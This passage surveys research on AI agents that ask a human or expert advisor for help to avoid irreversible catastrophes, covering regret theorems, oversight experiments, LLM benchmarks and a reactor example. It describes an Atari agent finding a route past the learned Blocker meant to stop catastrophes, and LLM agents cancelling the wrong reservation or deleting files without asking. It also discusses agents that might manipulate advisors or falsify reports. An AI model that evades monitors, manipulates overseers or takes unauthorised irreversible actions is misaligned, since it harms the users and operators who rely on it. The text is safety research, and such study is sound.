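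The proof treats every difference between the agent's and the advisor's situations as a possible catastrophe. A mistake in a familiar state changes the probabilities of the next states by at most L · r. In the one-dimensional example, these changes add up to about 0.01 over the run. On any round, the agent is therefore at most about 0.01 less likely than the advisor to be in any given set of good states, so it loses at most about 0.01 per round, or a million rewards over a hundred million rounds. The agent never uses the payoffs, so it doesn't need to know which states are good, and its guarantee holds for all payoffs at once.

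In general, the regret is at most of the order of

L · n^((2m+1)/(2m+2)) · (d · log n + 1/σ)

In one dimension, the bound grows like n^(3/4), ignoring the logarithm, and DRL has the same exponent. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko found the exponent (2m+1)/(2m+2) for infinitely many states in worlds where every mistake is recoverable. At least in these upper bounds, allowing traps doesn't make the exponent worse if the agent has an advisor.

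Regret is measured against the advisor's policy, however bad that policy is. If the advisor on the three-button machine always idled, the agent would learn to idle forever and have no regret. It would never find the working button, because the algorithm doesn't use rewards.

### A pessimist that asks in order to do better

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent relies on pessimism for safety. It asks an advisor for help because the advisor might know how to get more reward, whereas a DRL agent asks because an action might be unsafe.

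The agent has a countable set of world models, whose predictions may depend on the entire history, and a countable set of advisor models. Each set must include the true model. On each round, the agent selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. It then finds the minimum expected reward of each policy across the selected models, and prefers the policy whose minimum is highest.

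To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one advisor model from its current beliefs and calculates what the advisor would earn in that world. It asks if this exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. For example, if its worst-case value is 0.3, the advisor would earn 0.8, and the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.25. It also asks whenever its worst-case value is zero.

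Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's expected future reward eventually becomes at least as high as the advisor's. But they compare the agent with the advisor from the agent's current position. Like asymptotic optimality, this guarantee can hold even if the agent has already entered a trap, so they need a separate theorem for safety.

That theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any event E that the agent's models are powerful enough to detect, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause it is at most

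(1−β) / (c · w)

Here w is the initial probability of the true world model. The constant c compares w with the initial probability of a twin model, which is identical until E happens and gives no reward from then on. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can make the twin less likely relative to the true model. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. Any action that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or asks.

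Nobody has to describe E to the agent or even know that E is possible. But a strong guarantee requires extreme pessimism. With w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β = 0.9999999. The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of E, so it doesn't prevent the agent from repeating a disaster that the advisor has already caused.

The same caution applies to good events. On the machine that gives rewards only after ten consecutive presses, a DRL agent can make all ten even though its advisor almost never would. A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to do so, because ten presses in a row would also be unprecedented.

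Cohen and Hutter's agent can still do better than its advisor in simpler cases. In one example, the advisor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. In the long run, the agent chooses heads more than half the time for any value of β, so it earns more than the advisor's average of 0.75. Cohen and Hutter don't prove that it comes close to the maximum of 1. They also give no rate for any of the performance results, and note that traps make regret bounds impossible for the general class of worlds they consider.

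### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) presents the learner that Cohen described in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The learner acts only to the extent that the plausible models of the advisor agree, so its guarantee depends on which models count as plausible.

The imitator ranks the models by current probability. It keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of that model and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.01 and models with probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, it ignores the third, because 0.009 is less than 0.01 × 0.999. Unlike a DRL agent, which discards unlikely hypotheses for good, the imitator can use an ignored model again if later evidence favours it. If the true model has initial probability w, the chance that the imitator ever ignores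 it is at most α/w.

Let θ be the probability of asking on a given round and |A| the number of actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over the entire run is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

This allows infinitely many requests, but they must become less frequent. It follows that the expected number of requests in n rounds grows no faster than n^(2/3).

A simulated travel agency illustrates the method. An advisor recommends restaurants to three clients, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator has about half a million models of the advisor and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. It was tested in 20 runs of 32,768 rounds each. About three-eighths of the rounds call for a recommendation. The imitator asked the advisor an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left. If all the models start out equally likely, the theorem only limits the sum of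 θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too loose to be useful for a run of this length.

The main safety result limits the probability that the imitator causes an event the advisor would be unlikely to cause, provided that the world reacts to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If the advisor would never cause the event, the imitator won't either, unless it has ignored the true model. The bound is very weak for events that the advisor is merely unlikely to cause. With two actions, w = 0.1, α = 0.001 and 1,000 rounds, the advisor's probability of causing the event must be below about 10⁻⁷⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ to guarantee that the imitator's is at most 0.1. There is also a chance of up to 0.01 that the imitator ignores the true model at some point.

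The theorem covers any kind of world because an imitator doesn't have to predict what its actions will do. But the imitator can't plan to do better than the advisor. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their results are the need to include the true model and the need to choose α well.

### The four agents side by side

In the table, n is the number of rounds or the horizon, and m is the number of dimensions of a state.

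| | DRL (Kosoy) | Asking when unfamiliar (Plaut and colleagues) | Pessimist (Cohen and Hutter) | Imitator (Cohen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent knows at the start | The rewards and a finite list of worlds, each paired with a sane advisor | A simple class of policies that includes the advisor's, and how to measure distances between states | Countable sets of world models and advisor models that include the true ones | A countable set of advisor models that includes the true one |
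| What the advisor must do | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | Follow a fixed policy without randomness, whose actions carry over to similar states | Follow one of the modelled policies | Follow one of the modelled policies |
| Benchmark | Optimal policy, from the first round | Advisor, from the first round | Advisor, from the agent's current position | Advisor's behaviour |
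| Can it outdo the advisor? | Yes, and it approaches the optimum | Not by design | Yes, in some worlds | Not by design |
| How often it asks | About n^(1/4) times, with high probability | About n^((2m+1)/(2m+2)) times | With a probability that goes to zero at an unknown rate | At most about n^(2/3) times |
| Worlds covered | MDPs with finitely many states | MDPs, including those with infinitely many states | Any world in the set of models | Any world |

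DRL has the strongest benchmark and its agent asks least often as n grows, but it requires the most knowledge. On the three-button machine, a DRL agent learns to work all the time, while the imitator works only about as often as its advisor. The pessimist is guaranteed only to match the advisor in the long run, and only if idling earns at least a small reward, because its theorems require every true reward to exceed some positive minimum. The theorem of Plaut and colleagues doesn't apply, because this advisor chooses at random.

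The Berkeley agent has the advantage when nobody can write down the possible worlds. It relies on knowledge about the advisor's policy and about how similar situations are, so it can act in a world it has never modelled. However, a good distance measure for judging similarity also contains knowledge about the world. If the measure places two rooms with different wiring close together, the agent may press the wrong button without asking, just as a DRL agent may if its hypotheses wrongly treat the rooms as alike.

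### Which result came first?

Kosoy's 2019 paper claims the first regret bound for an agent that relies on outside knowledge or help to avoid traps. The first version of the Berkeley paper, *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (2025), claimed the first no-regret (sublinear regret) guarantee for general MDPs.

These claims conflict if "general" means only that the MDP may contain traps, because Kosoy's result is six years older, or more than seven if we count her 2017 posts. They don't conflict if "general" also means that the MDP may have infinitely many states, since her 2019 theorem doesn't cover that case. Kosoy also measures regret against the optimal policy, while Plaut and colleagues measure it against the advisor.

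The latest version of the Berkeley paper discusses Kosoy's result and claims only to give the first no-regret guarantee for "multichain" MDPs with infinitely many states, where multichain means that some states may be unreachable from others. Its conclusion still leaves out the qualification about infinitely many states. Plaut and colleagues published the paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

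Their comparison with Kosoy contains one mistake. They say her regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states, but it depends on the number of hypotheses. Kosoy explicitly leaves bounds in terms of states and actions to future work.

Plaut and colleagues also discuss a 2019 result by Maillard and colleagues for an agent that gets help in the form of trial runs from its current state. They note that the bound includes a measure of how bad an irreversible action can be, so both the regret and the amount of help can grow in proportion to the number of rounds in the worst case. A regret bound that grows this fast doesn't show that the agent learns, which makes the result a weaker rival to Kosoy's claim.

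Even the narrower Berkeley claim has a possible rival in Kosoy's 2017 paper *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which also covers worlds that depend on the entire history. As Cohen and colleagues explain for their own setting, such a world satisfies the Markov property if we treat the whole history as the state, but then there are infinitely many states and none ever recurs. Kosoy's theorem that regret goes to zero also holds in these worlds, even with traps. Plaut and colleagues don't discuss this result.

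Neither theorem implies the other. Kosoy's requires a countable list of hypotheses that includes the true world, and an advisor who becomes more rational as the horizon grows. The Berkeley theorem needs no list of worlds and gives an explicit rate for a fixed advisor, but it requires local generalization and guarantees only that the agent matches that advisor. Its claim to be first is easiest to defend if limited to agents that have no model of how the world works.

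## What has been learned from building agents that ask for help?

Nobody appears to have built a DRL agent, even for a toy world like the three-button machine. Kosoy constructed the algorithm to prove a regret bound. A small version would be easy to program, but it would mostly confirm what anyone can work out by hand. The agent most similar in form is the one in *Asking for Help with a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, a University of Waterloo thesis. It can query a teacher in any state for a fixed penalty, and it decides whether to ask by estimating how much the answer would improve its later choices. But it asks to learn faster, not to avoid traps.

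Other researchers have built agents that must also decide whether to act or ask for help, but that don't use DRL's list of hypotheses. Their experiments test some of DRL's assumptions one at a time.

### What it costs a person to watch

The best measurement of the human labour involved comes from *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), in which an agent learned three Atari games under human oversight. The overseer saw every action before it took effect and could replace it with a safe one, and the agent received a penalty for each blocked action. After 4.5 hours, a neural network trained to imitate the overseer's decisions, called the Blocker, took over for the rest of the training. The human decided when to intervene, so the experiment tests whether a helper can be reliable and quick enough, but not whether an agent asks at the right times.

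The researchers chose which events to count as catastrophes: in Pong, the agent's paddle coming close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, the agent shooting its own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, the agent losing a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With oversight, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, oversight reduced deaths from one in every 200 frames to one in every 10,000 but did not eliminate them.

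An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had done much worse. The agent can score more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another, which was to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20. So a modest number of labelling errors probably caused many of the deaths. The overseers, who were two of the researchers, seem to have made fatal mistakes within a few hours, which a sane advisor in Kosoy's sense never does.

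A comparison group received the same penalties, but nobody blocked its actions after an initial period, and it never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agent forgot how bad the catastrophes were. As its network kept learning, its probability of taking a catastrophic action moved between one in a billion and three in ten, and it had to repeat the mistake to relearn the penalty. A DRL agent can't forget in this way because it never restores a hypothesis it has ruled out. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so an agent that uses one may become dangerous again after it has stopped asking for help.

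Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time by multiplying three numbers: the seconds needed to judge one frame, the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and the number of attempted catastrophes that the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong this gives

0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 ≈ 4.4 hours

The middle number is low because a new agent keeps trying catastrophic actions. The number rises to about 100,000 once the agent has learned to avoid them. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with dangerous ledges, so the researchers expected that a human would have to watch for at least a year.

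DRL's agent learns from what the advisor does, so it needs no examples of attempted catastrophes. In the earlier example with ten hypotheses, the theory allows an average of about 61,000 delegations, which would take less than 14 hours at 0.8 seconds each. But the theory doesn't predict when the requests will come, so the advisor would have to be available for the entire run. The world would also have to wait for each answer. Saunders and colleagues had to slow the games down while the human was watching.

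They also chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. The overseer could see the paddle approaching the forbidden zone and move it away without being good at Pong. Losing a point is different because the decisive error may have come hundreds of frames earlier. Under Kosoy's definition, the error is the action that destroys the long-run value, even if the damage appears much later. A DRL advisor would therefore have to understand the game much better than these overseers did.

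Researchers often replace the human with a program to save labor and time. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, did so because a real person would have had a huge amount of work and would have slowed training unacceptably. In robotics, people still take part, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several later methods. HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over from the robot, while ThriftyDAgger bases interventions on how novel and how risky a situation is. RLIF treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so it doesn't have to assume that the person's correction is nearly optimal. HIL-SERL stores corrections as training data. The operator generally still has to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps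 the human as a fallback.

### Does the agent's uncertainty signal danger?

The helper can stop watching constantly only if the agent itself recognises dangerous moments. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right, so the agent learns only to run right. In the test, the coin can be anywhere, and the agent often jumps over it.

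The helper was a second network that had trained with the coin in random places. The agent asked for help whenever its uncertainty exceeded a threshold. The researchers varied this threshold so they could compare methods that asked equally often. They ran each experiment on 1,000 versions of the game.

Trinh and colleagues computed five measures of uncertainty from the probabilities that the agent assigned to its possible actions. Using any of the five to decide when to ask for help improved on the agent playing alone. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall and found no coin there, and it rarely asked when it passed the coin. An agent that asked with a fixed probability on each step did significantly better. Trinh and colleagues also tried a detector that flags images unlike those in training, which did about as well as random asking.

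The likely reason is that the agent's network doesn't represent the coin at all, because during training it could earn every reward without looking for it. In DRL's terms, the coin doesn't matter under any of the agent's hypotheses, so the agent can't be uncertain about whether it matters. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues wouldn't apply for a related reason, since they require a measure of distance that places a coin in the middle of the level far from a coin at the end.

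To find out how much better the timing could be, Trinh and colleagues trained a separate network on the test version of the game to choose between the agent and the helper. It asked for help on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. It clearly outperformed random asking, so the images contain useful signals. But the network learned those signals by training in the situations the agent was supposed to be unprepared for.

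In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. An agent that has mastered easier training tasks is given unfamiliar ones. It can hand control to an expert at any step, but it loses some reward for each step the expert takes. When this penalty is largest, an agent that always hands over control ends up with a reward of about zero.

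The agent has no access to the expert before the test, so the researchers had to set its threshold without one. They used the trained agent as the expert and a less trained copy as the novice, then picked the threshold that worked best for this pair on the training tasks. This method worked fairly well. Replacing it with perfect knowledge of the test changed the results little in most environments.

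No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random often did as well as the complicated methods or better. In ten environments, a network trained on the test tasks did much better than the best ordinary method. Danesh and colleagues conclude that a threshold on a single uncertainty score is too simple a rule. In 15 environments, networks given the raw images learned better rules than those given only the novice's internal signals, which suggests that agents trained to act alone don't develop a usable signal of when they need help.

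These results are evidence against the shortcut of training a capable agent first and then having it ask when it seems unsure. They are weaker evidence against DRL itself, because a DRL agent uses its models of the advisor to decide whether to ask, and the experimenters didn't give their agents a model of the helper.

### Language models that can ask a person

Language models can draw on much more knowledge when deciding whether to ask for help than a network trained on only one game. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether models detect missing information. They removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" may leave out how short a stop must be to qualify as quick. The model usually discovers such a gap only after it has started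 work, and it can then ask a simulated person. This person is played by another language model, which supplies the missing fact only if the question is about that fact.

The table shows how often four leading models of early 2026 solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database, all facts given | Database, must ask | Programming, all facts given | Programming, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
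| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

A task counts as solved only if the model fills in every missing fact, so the scores make the models seem to ask less often than they do. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about roughly 61 per cent of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex about roughly 14 per cent. On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than half of the missing facts. Only a quarter to a little over half of the models' questions, depending on the model and the type of task, concerned a missing fact.

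So these models often failed to detect gaps in their information. DRL rules out this failure by assuming that the true world is on the agent's list. But training seems to reduce it. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions that covered as many gaps as possible. Its questions improved, and it solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it hadn't been trained on.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) supports this with a different task, in which a model either decides a case or passes it on. Models differed widely in how readily they passed cases on, even within one model family, and the differences were unrelated to model size. Models trained on examples of explicit reasoning about uncertainty and how bad errors would be made nearly optimal decisions, even in fields they hadn't trained on. This is encouraging for DRL, which also uses explicit reasoning to decide whether to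 ask. However, the designer of such a test knows the right answer and how bad each error would be, which nobody knows in advance for a trap.

People may also disagree about when a model should ask. *DelegationBench* (2026) compares ten models with human annotators. The typical model acted without asking in 92 per cent of trials that involved publishing or social media, but in 30 per cent of those that involved files. Each model was scored on how well its rate of acting separated the scenarios in which most annotators wanted it to act from the others. The scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that acted more often almost always scored lower, so the scores may reflect a general readiness to act more than any skill in telling the scenarios apart.

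### Irreversible actions on the wrong record

An agent can rerun a failed database query, but it may not be able to recover a cancelled booking or a deleted folder. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a tool for one irreversible action and varied what the models could find out before using it. In one task, the user wants to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", but two people have that name, so the model should ask which one the user means.

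The researchers used 16 such tasks and ran each model 80 times per condition. The table shows how often the models went ahead with the action. The middle column gives the average for 36 earlier models, and the last column gives the range for three of the newest (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra).

| What the search returns | Earlier models | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
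| The first of two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The first of two, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| The first of two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both reservations | 20% | 0% |

When the search gives no sign of a second reservation, the model faces a version of the two-world problem. It gets much the same information whether one reservation exists or two, so even with better judgment it couldn't be more careful when there are two. Only a better search or a habit of always asking would help. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a standard test of retail assistants, and the search returned that customer first. Earlier models then changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. A search that also checked the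 street prevented most of the drop in performance, as long as the user knew the street and told the truth.

The count of two is more revealing because the models had the evidence. Most of the earlier models could report the count when the researchers asked about it separately, yet most of these still acted in at least a quarter of their runs. Noticing a danger and stopping because of it were separate skills for these language models. In DRL, the safety check prevents this gap by tying the agent's caution to what it knows.

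The newest models had both skills, always opening the second reservation and then cancelling neither. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned for longer, it opened the second record in over 90 per cent of runs, up from under 10 per cent. It then acted on an ambiguous request in fewer than 5 per cent of runs, but still acted nearly every time when only one record matched. Telling the earlier models to do only what the user's words authorised reduced their rate of acting on a count of two from 54 to 9 per cent, but also made most of them much less likely to act when there was only one match.

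The experiments also included users who were wrong. When the user said a folder was empty but its record showed one item, reliable earlier models deleted it in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent when the user said nothing about its contents, because the false statement gave them something to check. But when the user said there was only one matching reservation and the search counted two, the models acted 78 per cent of the time instead of 65. A user's mistake can therefore make an agent more or less careful, depending on which fact the user gets wrong. DRL does not account for this kind of error, since its advisor contributes actions and is assumed to choose them sanely.

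### Do agents ask less over time and outgrow their helpers?

Requests are supposed to become a vanishing share of the rounds in DRL, but these experiments hardly test that. The agents in CoinRun and in the comparison of 19 environments don't learn from the help they get. Their thresholds stay fixed, so they would ask as often in the thousandth game as in the first. The language models start each task afresh. In the Atari experiment, the human left after a few hours, once the Blocker imitated the human's decisions well enough to take over, but the agent never learned when to ask. The travel-agency simulation comes closer to a test because its imitator keeps learning from the answers. It made about one request for every 25 recommendations.

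*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a driving agent that asks for help when it is uncertain, follows the expert for several consecutive steps, and then must act alone for a while. Its requests should become less frequent as it becomes more confident. The agent evaluates the expert's actions with the same reward as its own, so that it can learn to drive better than the expert. The agent and expert divide the work much as they do in DRL, but a forced period of independence could begin just before a trap, where a DRL agent would ask again.

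Some evidence suggests that an agent and its helper can do better together than the helper alone. In CoinRun, networks that had learned when to switch between the agent and the expert outperformed the expert, even though the expert had trained on that version of the game. DRL makes the stronger prediction that an agent will come to outperform even a very inefficient advisor. None of the experiments covered here tests this with an advisor who is safe but mostly useless.

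Agents have usually done worse when researchers made the helper worse. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (2022) reports that a maze-running agent did significantly worse when its simulated coach often pointed to a neighbouring square by mistake. In *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), performance declined steadily from the best of four advisors to the worst, although the algorithm in that experiment was meant to evaluate advisors, not surpass them. Neither result contradicts Kosoy's theorem, which concerns the long-run performance of an agent that plans using a list of models that includes the true one. But the results suggest that ordinary learning algorithms won't stop depending on the helper's skill on their own.

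### Catastrophes in worlds that reset

Almost all of this evidence comes from environments where nothing is lost permanently. After a death in Road Runner or a missed coin in CoinRun, the game starts again. The folders and reservations that Zhao and colleagues use exist only in a test environment, and each run begins with a new copy. Danesh and colleagues list testing only in episodic environments as a limitation, along with the simulated experts and the fixed penalty for asking for help.

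When agents are tested with resets, a method can earn a high average reward and still be useless against traps. Random asking does well in CoinRun because the score is an average over many games, and one lucky request can rescue a whole game. But suppose an agent has a single life, with ten moments at which its own choice would be fatal. If it asks at random on 90 per cent of steps, its chance of surviving all ten is only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. An agent that asks on just 1 per cent of steps survives if those steps include all ten moments.

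Resets also let the agent learn from its own disasters. The network that timed its requests so well in CoinRun had practised on the test levels, where it could miss the coin repeatedly. In a world with traps, it could not have learned this skill from experience.

An agent with a perfect record in such tests may still pose a substantial risk. If it cancels the wrong reservation in 1 per cent of ambiguous cases, it has about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 80 runs without a mistake. In a thousand real requests of this kind, it would cancel about ten wrong reservations. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without an error, and those runs would have to resemble the situations the agent will meet.

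## What would a practical learning protocol look like?

DRL's guarantee applies once a designer has specified the states, the actions, the reward and the list of hypotheses. The designer also has to decide how a human takes over, how quickly, and how often the agent may interrupt that person. Running a chemical reactor is an example of what these choices involve.

### A reactor and its operator

Suppose a chemical reactor runs a reaction that gives off heat. It makes more product per hour at higher temperatures, but above some limit the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, and the runaway reaction destroys the reactor. An operator sets the temperature, feed and cooling from a console, and the agent can enter the same settings. Each round lasts a minute.

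The designer first needs the list of hypotheses. If the engineers consider ten values each for how much heat the reaction gives off, how blocked the cooling pipes are and how active the catalyst is, they get 1,000 possible reactors. Pairing each with four kinds of operator gives 4,000 hypotheses. Engineers can simulate the reactors, but DRL also needs a model of an operator who behaves safely in each one. In a reactor with blocked pipes, that operator never chooses a setting that the blockage would make fatal. If the real operator doesn't know about the blockage, the true combination of reactor and operator isn't on the list.

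On the first round, the agent draws a hypothesis whose best policy raises the temperature from 80 to 85 degrees. It then has to check whether the operator might do the same under every surviving hypothesis. A neural network trained on the plant's logs could model the operator, but it would normally give every possible entry at least a tiny probability, so even shutting off the cooling would pass DRL's check. The designer would therefore need to set a minimum probability. If it were once in 10,000 minutes, the agent would accept a mistake that operators make twice a week and reject a useful adjustment that they make once a month.

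If the check fails, the agent delegates and the operator takes over for one minute. In most minutes, the operator doesn't change anything. If they raise the temperature once per eight-hour shift, the agent needs an average of 480 delegations to see it happen, which is a full shift of the operator's time. Shortening rounds to one second wouldn't reduce that time, and it would weaken the guarantee. The operator would be 60 times less likely to make the change in each round, and a recoverable mistake would lose 60 times as many rounds. Each of these effects multiplies the horizon that Kosoy's bound requires by roughly 60, so the horizon would be about 3,600 times as many rounds, or 60 times as many hours.

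The designer could instead treat a plan for the entire shift as one action. The operator would get at most one request per shift and could study the plan as a whole. But if the best plan has ten decisions and the operator gets each right a fifth of the time, they would produce the whole plan about once in ten million shifts. The agent also couldn't outperform the operator by combining their rare good steps, because each action would be a complete plan.

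The theory also assumes that nothing changes while the advisor decides, but a reactor keeps heating up while the operator reads the screen. If the operator needs five minutes to understand the situation and the runaway is three minutes away, the agent has asked too late. The hypotheses would have to include this delay so that the agent asks early enough. An automatic shutdown system would help, since a shutdown isn't a trap. But if restarting takes three days, one unnecessary shutdown loses 4,320 rounds of production, and the horizon has to grow accordingly. Even if the agent asks only five times per shift, the operator may have to follow the process all day to respond well.

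Someone also has to supply the reward. Meters show the volume of product every minute, but the laboratory may take hours to measure its purity, and the plant may not measure how much a hot run corrodes the vessel. An agent that gets its reward from the meters alone would run the reactor hot and ignore the corrosion. The designer can add the purity results to the reward when they arrive, but a person has to tell the agent how much the corrosion matters.

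### Asking questions as well as handing over control

Kosoy's dialogic reinforcement learning lets the agent ask about such things directly. When she described it, she considered it the most promising alignment scheme she knew. As in her earlier theorem about uncertain advisors, the agent should eventually do as well as possible according to the advisor's values and beliefs, but the advisor can now also express these in words.

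Each question has two parts. The first is an expression in a formal language that can describe the world, the advisor's values, and the ways the agent might manipulate the advisor. It might represent the probability of a statement or the expected value of a quantity, such as the loss from running the reactor at 90 degrees for 100 hours. The second is a translation into ordinary language, with an argument that the translation is accurate. The operator accepts, rejects or grades the translation, and answers the question if they can. Once the operator and the agent agree on a term such as "overheating", the agent can use it to explain more complicated terms.

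A question can itself do damage, because the agent might find one that manipulates the operator. Kosoy's defence is quantilization, a technique from the AI researcher Jessica Taylor. The agent starts with a baseline, a harmless way of generating options, and chooses at random from the best fraction φ of what the baseline produces. If the baseline produces a harmful option with probability p, the agent chooses one with probability at most p/φ.

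Suppose one random question in a thousand is useful and one in a billion is harmful. With φ = 0.001, the agent can ask mostly useful questions, and each has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. Over a thousand questions, the risk of asking any harmful question is at most 0.1 per cent. An agent that picked the highest-scoring question might choose a harmful one every time. Kosoy assumes that finding a useful question takes much less optimisation than finding a malicious one, and the defence fails if the two are about equally rare. To guard against misleading translations, she also proposes that the agent argue against its own translation, as in debate.

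The agent's physical actions need a safe baseline too. Kosoy suggests that the agent start by doing nothing or imitating a human, and depart from that baseline as it learns. Doing nothing isn't safe for a reactor that produces heat, so the agent would have to start by imitating the operator.

Kosoy wanted to assume little about the advisor's competence, so advisors may refuse to answer, change their minds or contradict themselves. The agent prioritizes later answers over earlier ones and asks the advisor to resolve contradictions. If refusals leave gaps, Kosoy would compare the agent only with one that knows every answer the advisor can give. Before an irreversible step, the agent explains what the advisor gains and gives up with each choice and asks for a committed answer. It asks as late as it safely can, to leave time for thought. If the advisor changes their mind afterwards, the agent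 does the best it can in the new situation.

Kosoy also considered adding a hypothesis that all the agent's assumptions are wrong and that shutting down is by far the best action. The agent would shut down as soon as it thought the advisor was likely enough to confirm this hypothesis later. She acknowledged that this doesn't help if the advisor would confirm it only after a catastrophe.

She didn't prove a regret bound for dialogic reinforcement learning, but proposed a simplified game as a starting point. The agent can take an action, which earns a reward and ends the game, or ask a question. A question gets the number the agent asked for, gets no answer, or ends the game with no reward. Suppose one of two actions earns 1 and the other earns 0, so guessing earns 0.5 on average. If each new wording of a question has a 50 per cent chance of getting the answer and a 1 per cent chance of ending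 the game, an agent that keeps asking until it gets an answer earns about 0.98 on average. If the two chances are equal, it earns 0.5, the same as guessing. The open problem is to find assumptions under which an agent can do well with few questions.

A commenter objected that the design had many parts and would look less complex if someone proved it was the universal answer to a formal question. Kosoy doubted that alignment could be reduced to such simple assumptions, and said that most of the parts correspond to a fact about people, such as that others can manipulate them. This is a fair defence of the complexity, but someone still has to check each assumption about people before using the system.

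### Not making things worse

DRL requires an operator who never causes a runaway. In March 2021, Kosoy proposed Hippocratic timeline-driven learning (HTDL), which allows the advisor to fail. She considers its assumptions weaker than DRL's.

It is named after her "Hippocratic principle", which says that an AI shouldn't be expected, given the advisor's own beliefs, to make things worse than if the advisor had handled them alone. If a designer's AI follows this principle, running it is at least as good, in the designer's own view, as continuing to work without it.

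To state this formally, let T be any event at which somebody might stop and judge the outcome. In each possible universe, V(advisor, T) is the expected value at T, as the advisor would judge it, if the advisor works alone, and V(agent, T) is the same with the agent running. For some small number κ and every choice of T, Kosoy requires

average over universes of max(0, V(advisor, T) − V(agent, T)) ≤ κ

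Because of the maximum, a gain in one universe can't make up for a loss in another. Suppose two universes are equally likely, and the agent gains 0.3 in one and loses 0.1 in the other. The average improves by 0.1, but the left side is 0.05, so the agent breaks the rule if κ is less than 0.05. The average uses the agent's initial beliefs, so the promise is less useful if those beliefs are inaccurate.

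An agent that always delegates meets the condition trivially. To do better, HTDL uses the advisor's forecasts. Suppose the operator has a month to get a new recipe running at full output. They regularly report their chances of succeeding and failing by various times if they continued alone. They currently give themselves a 20 per cent chance of eventual success and a 0.01 per cent chance of failing within the next hour. Kosoy counts any manipulation of the operator or falsification of the reports as a failure.

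The agent learns to predict what the operator would do and what they would report afterwards. It can draw several one-hour plans from its model of the operator and follow the one it predicts will lead to the best forecast. If it draws k plans, the chance that any of them leads to failure within the hour is at most k times the chance that the operator would cause a failure in that time. After the hour, the operator makes a new forecast and the agent can repeat the procedure.

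The table shows how the number of plans affects the result. It assumes that the agent predicts perfectly and that, unless something goes wrong, the operator's chance of success after an hour is normally distributed with a mean of 20 per cent and a standard deviation of one percentage point.

| Plans compared | Average gain if nothing goes wrong | Highest possible chance of failure in the hour | Worst-case change in the chance of success |
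|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 points | 0.1% | +1.5 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 1% | +2.3 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points | 10% | +0.9 points |
| 10,000 | 3.9 points | 100% | −20 points |

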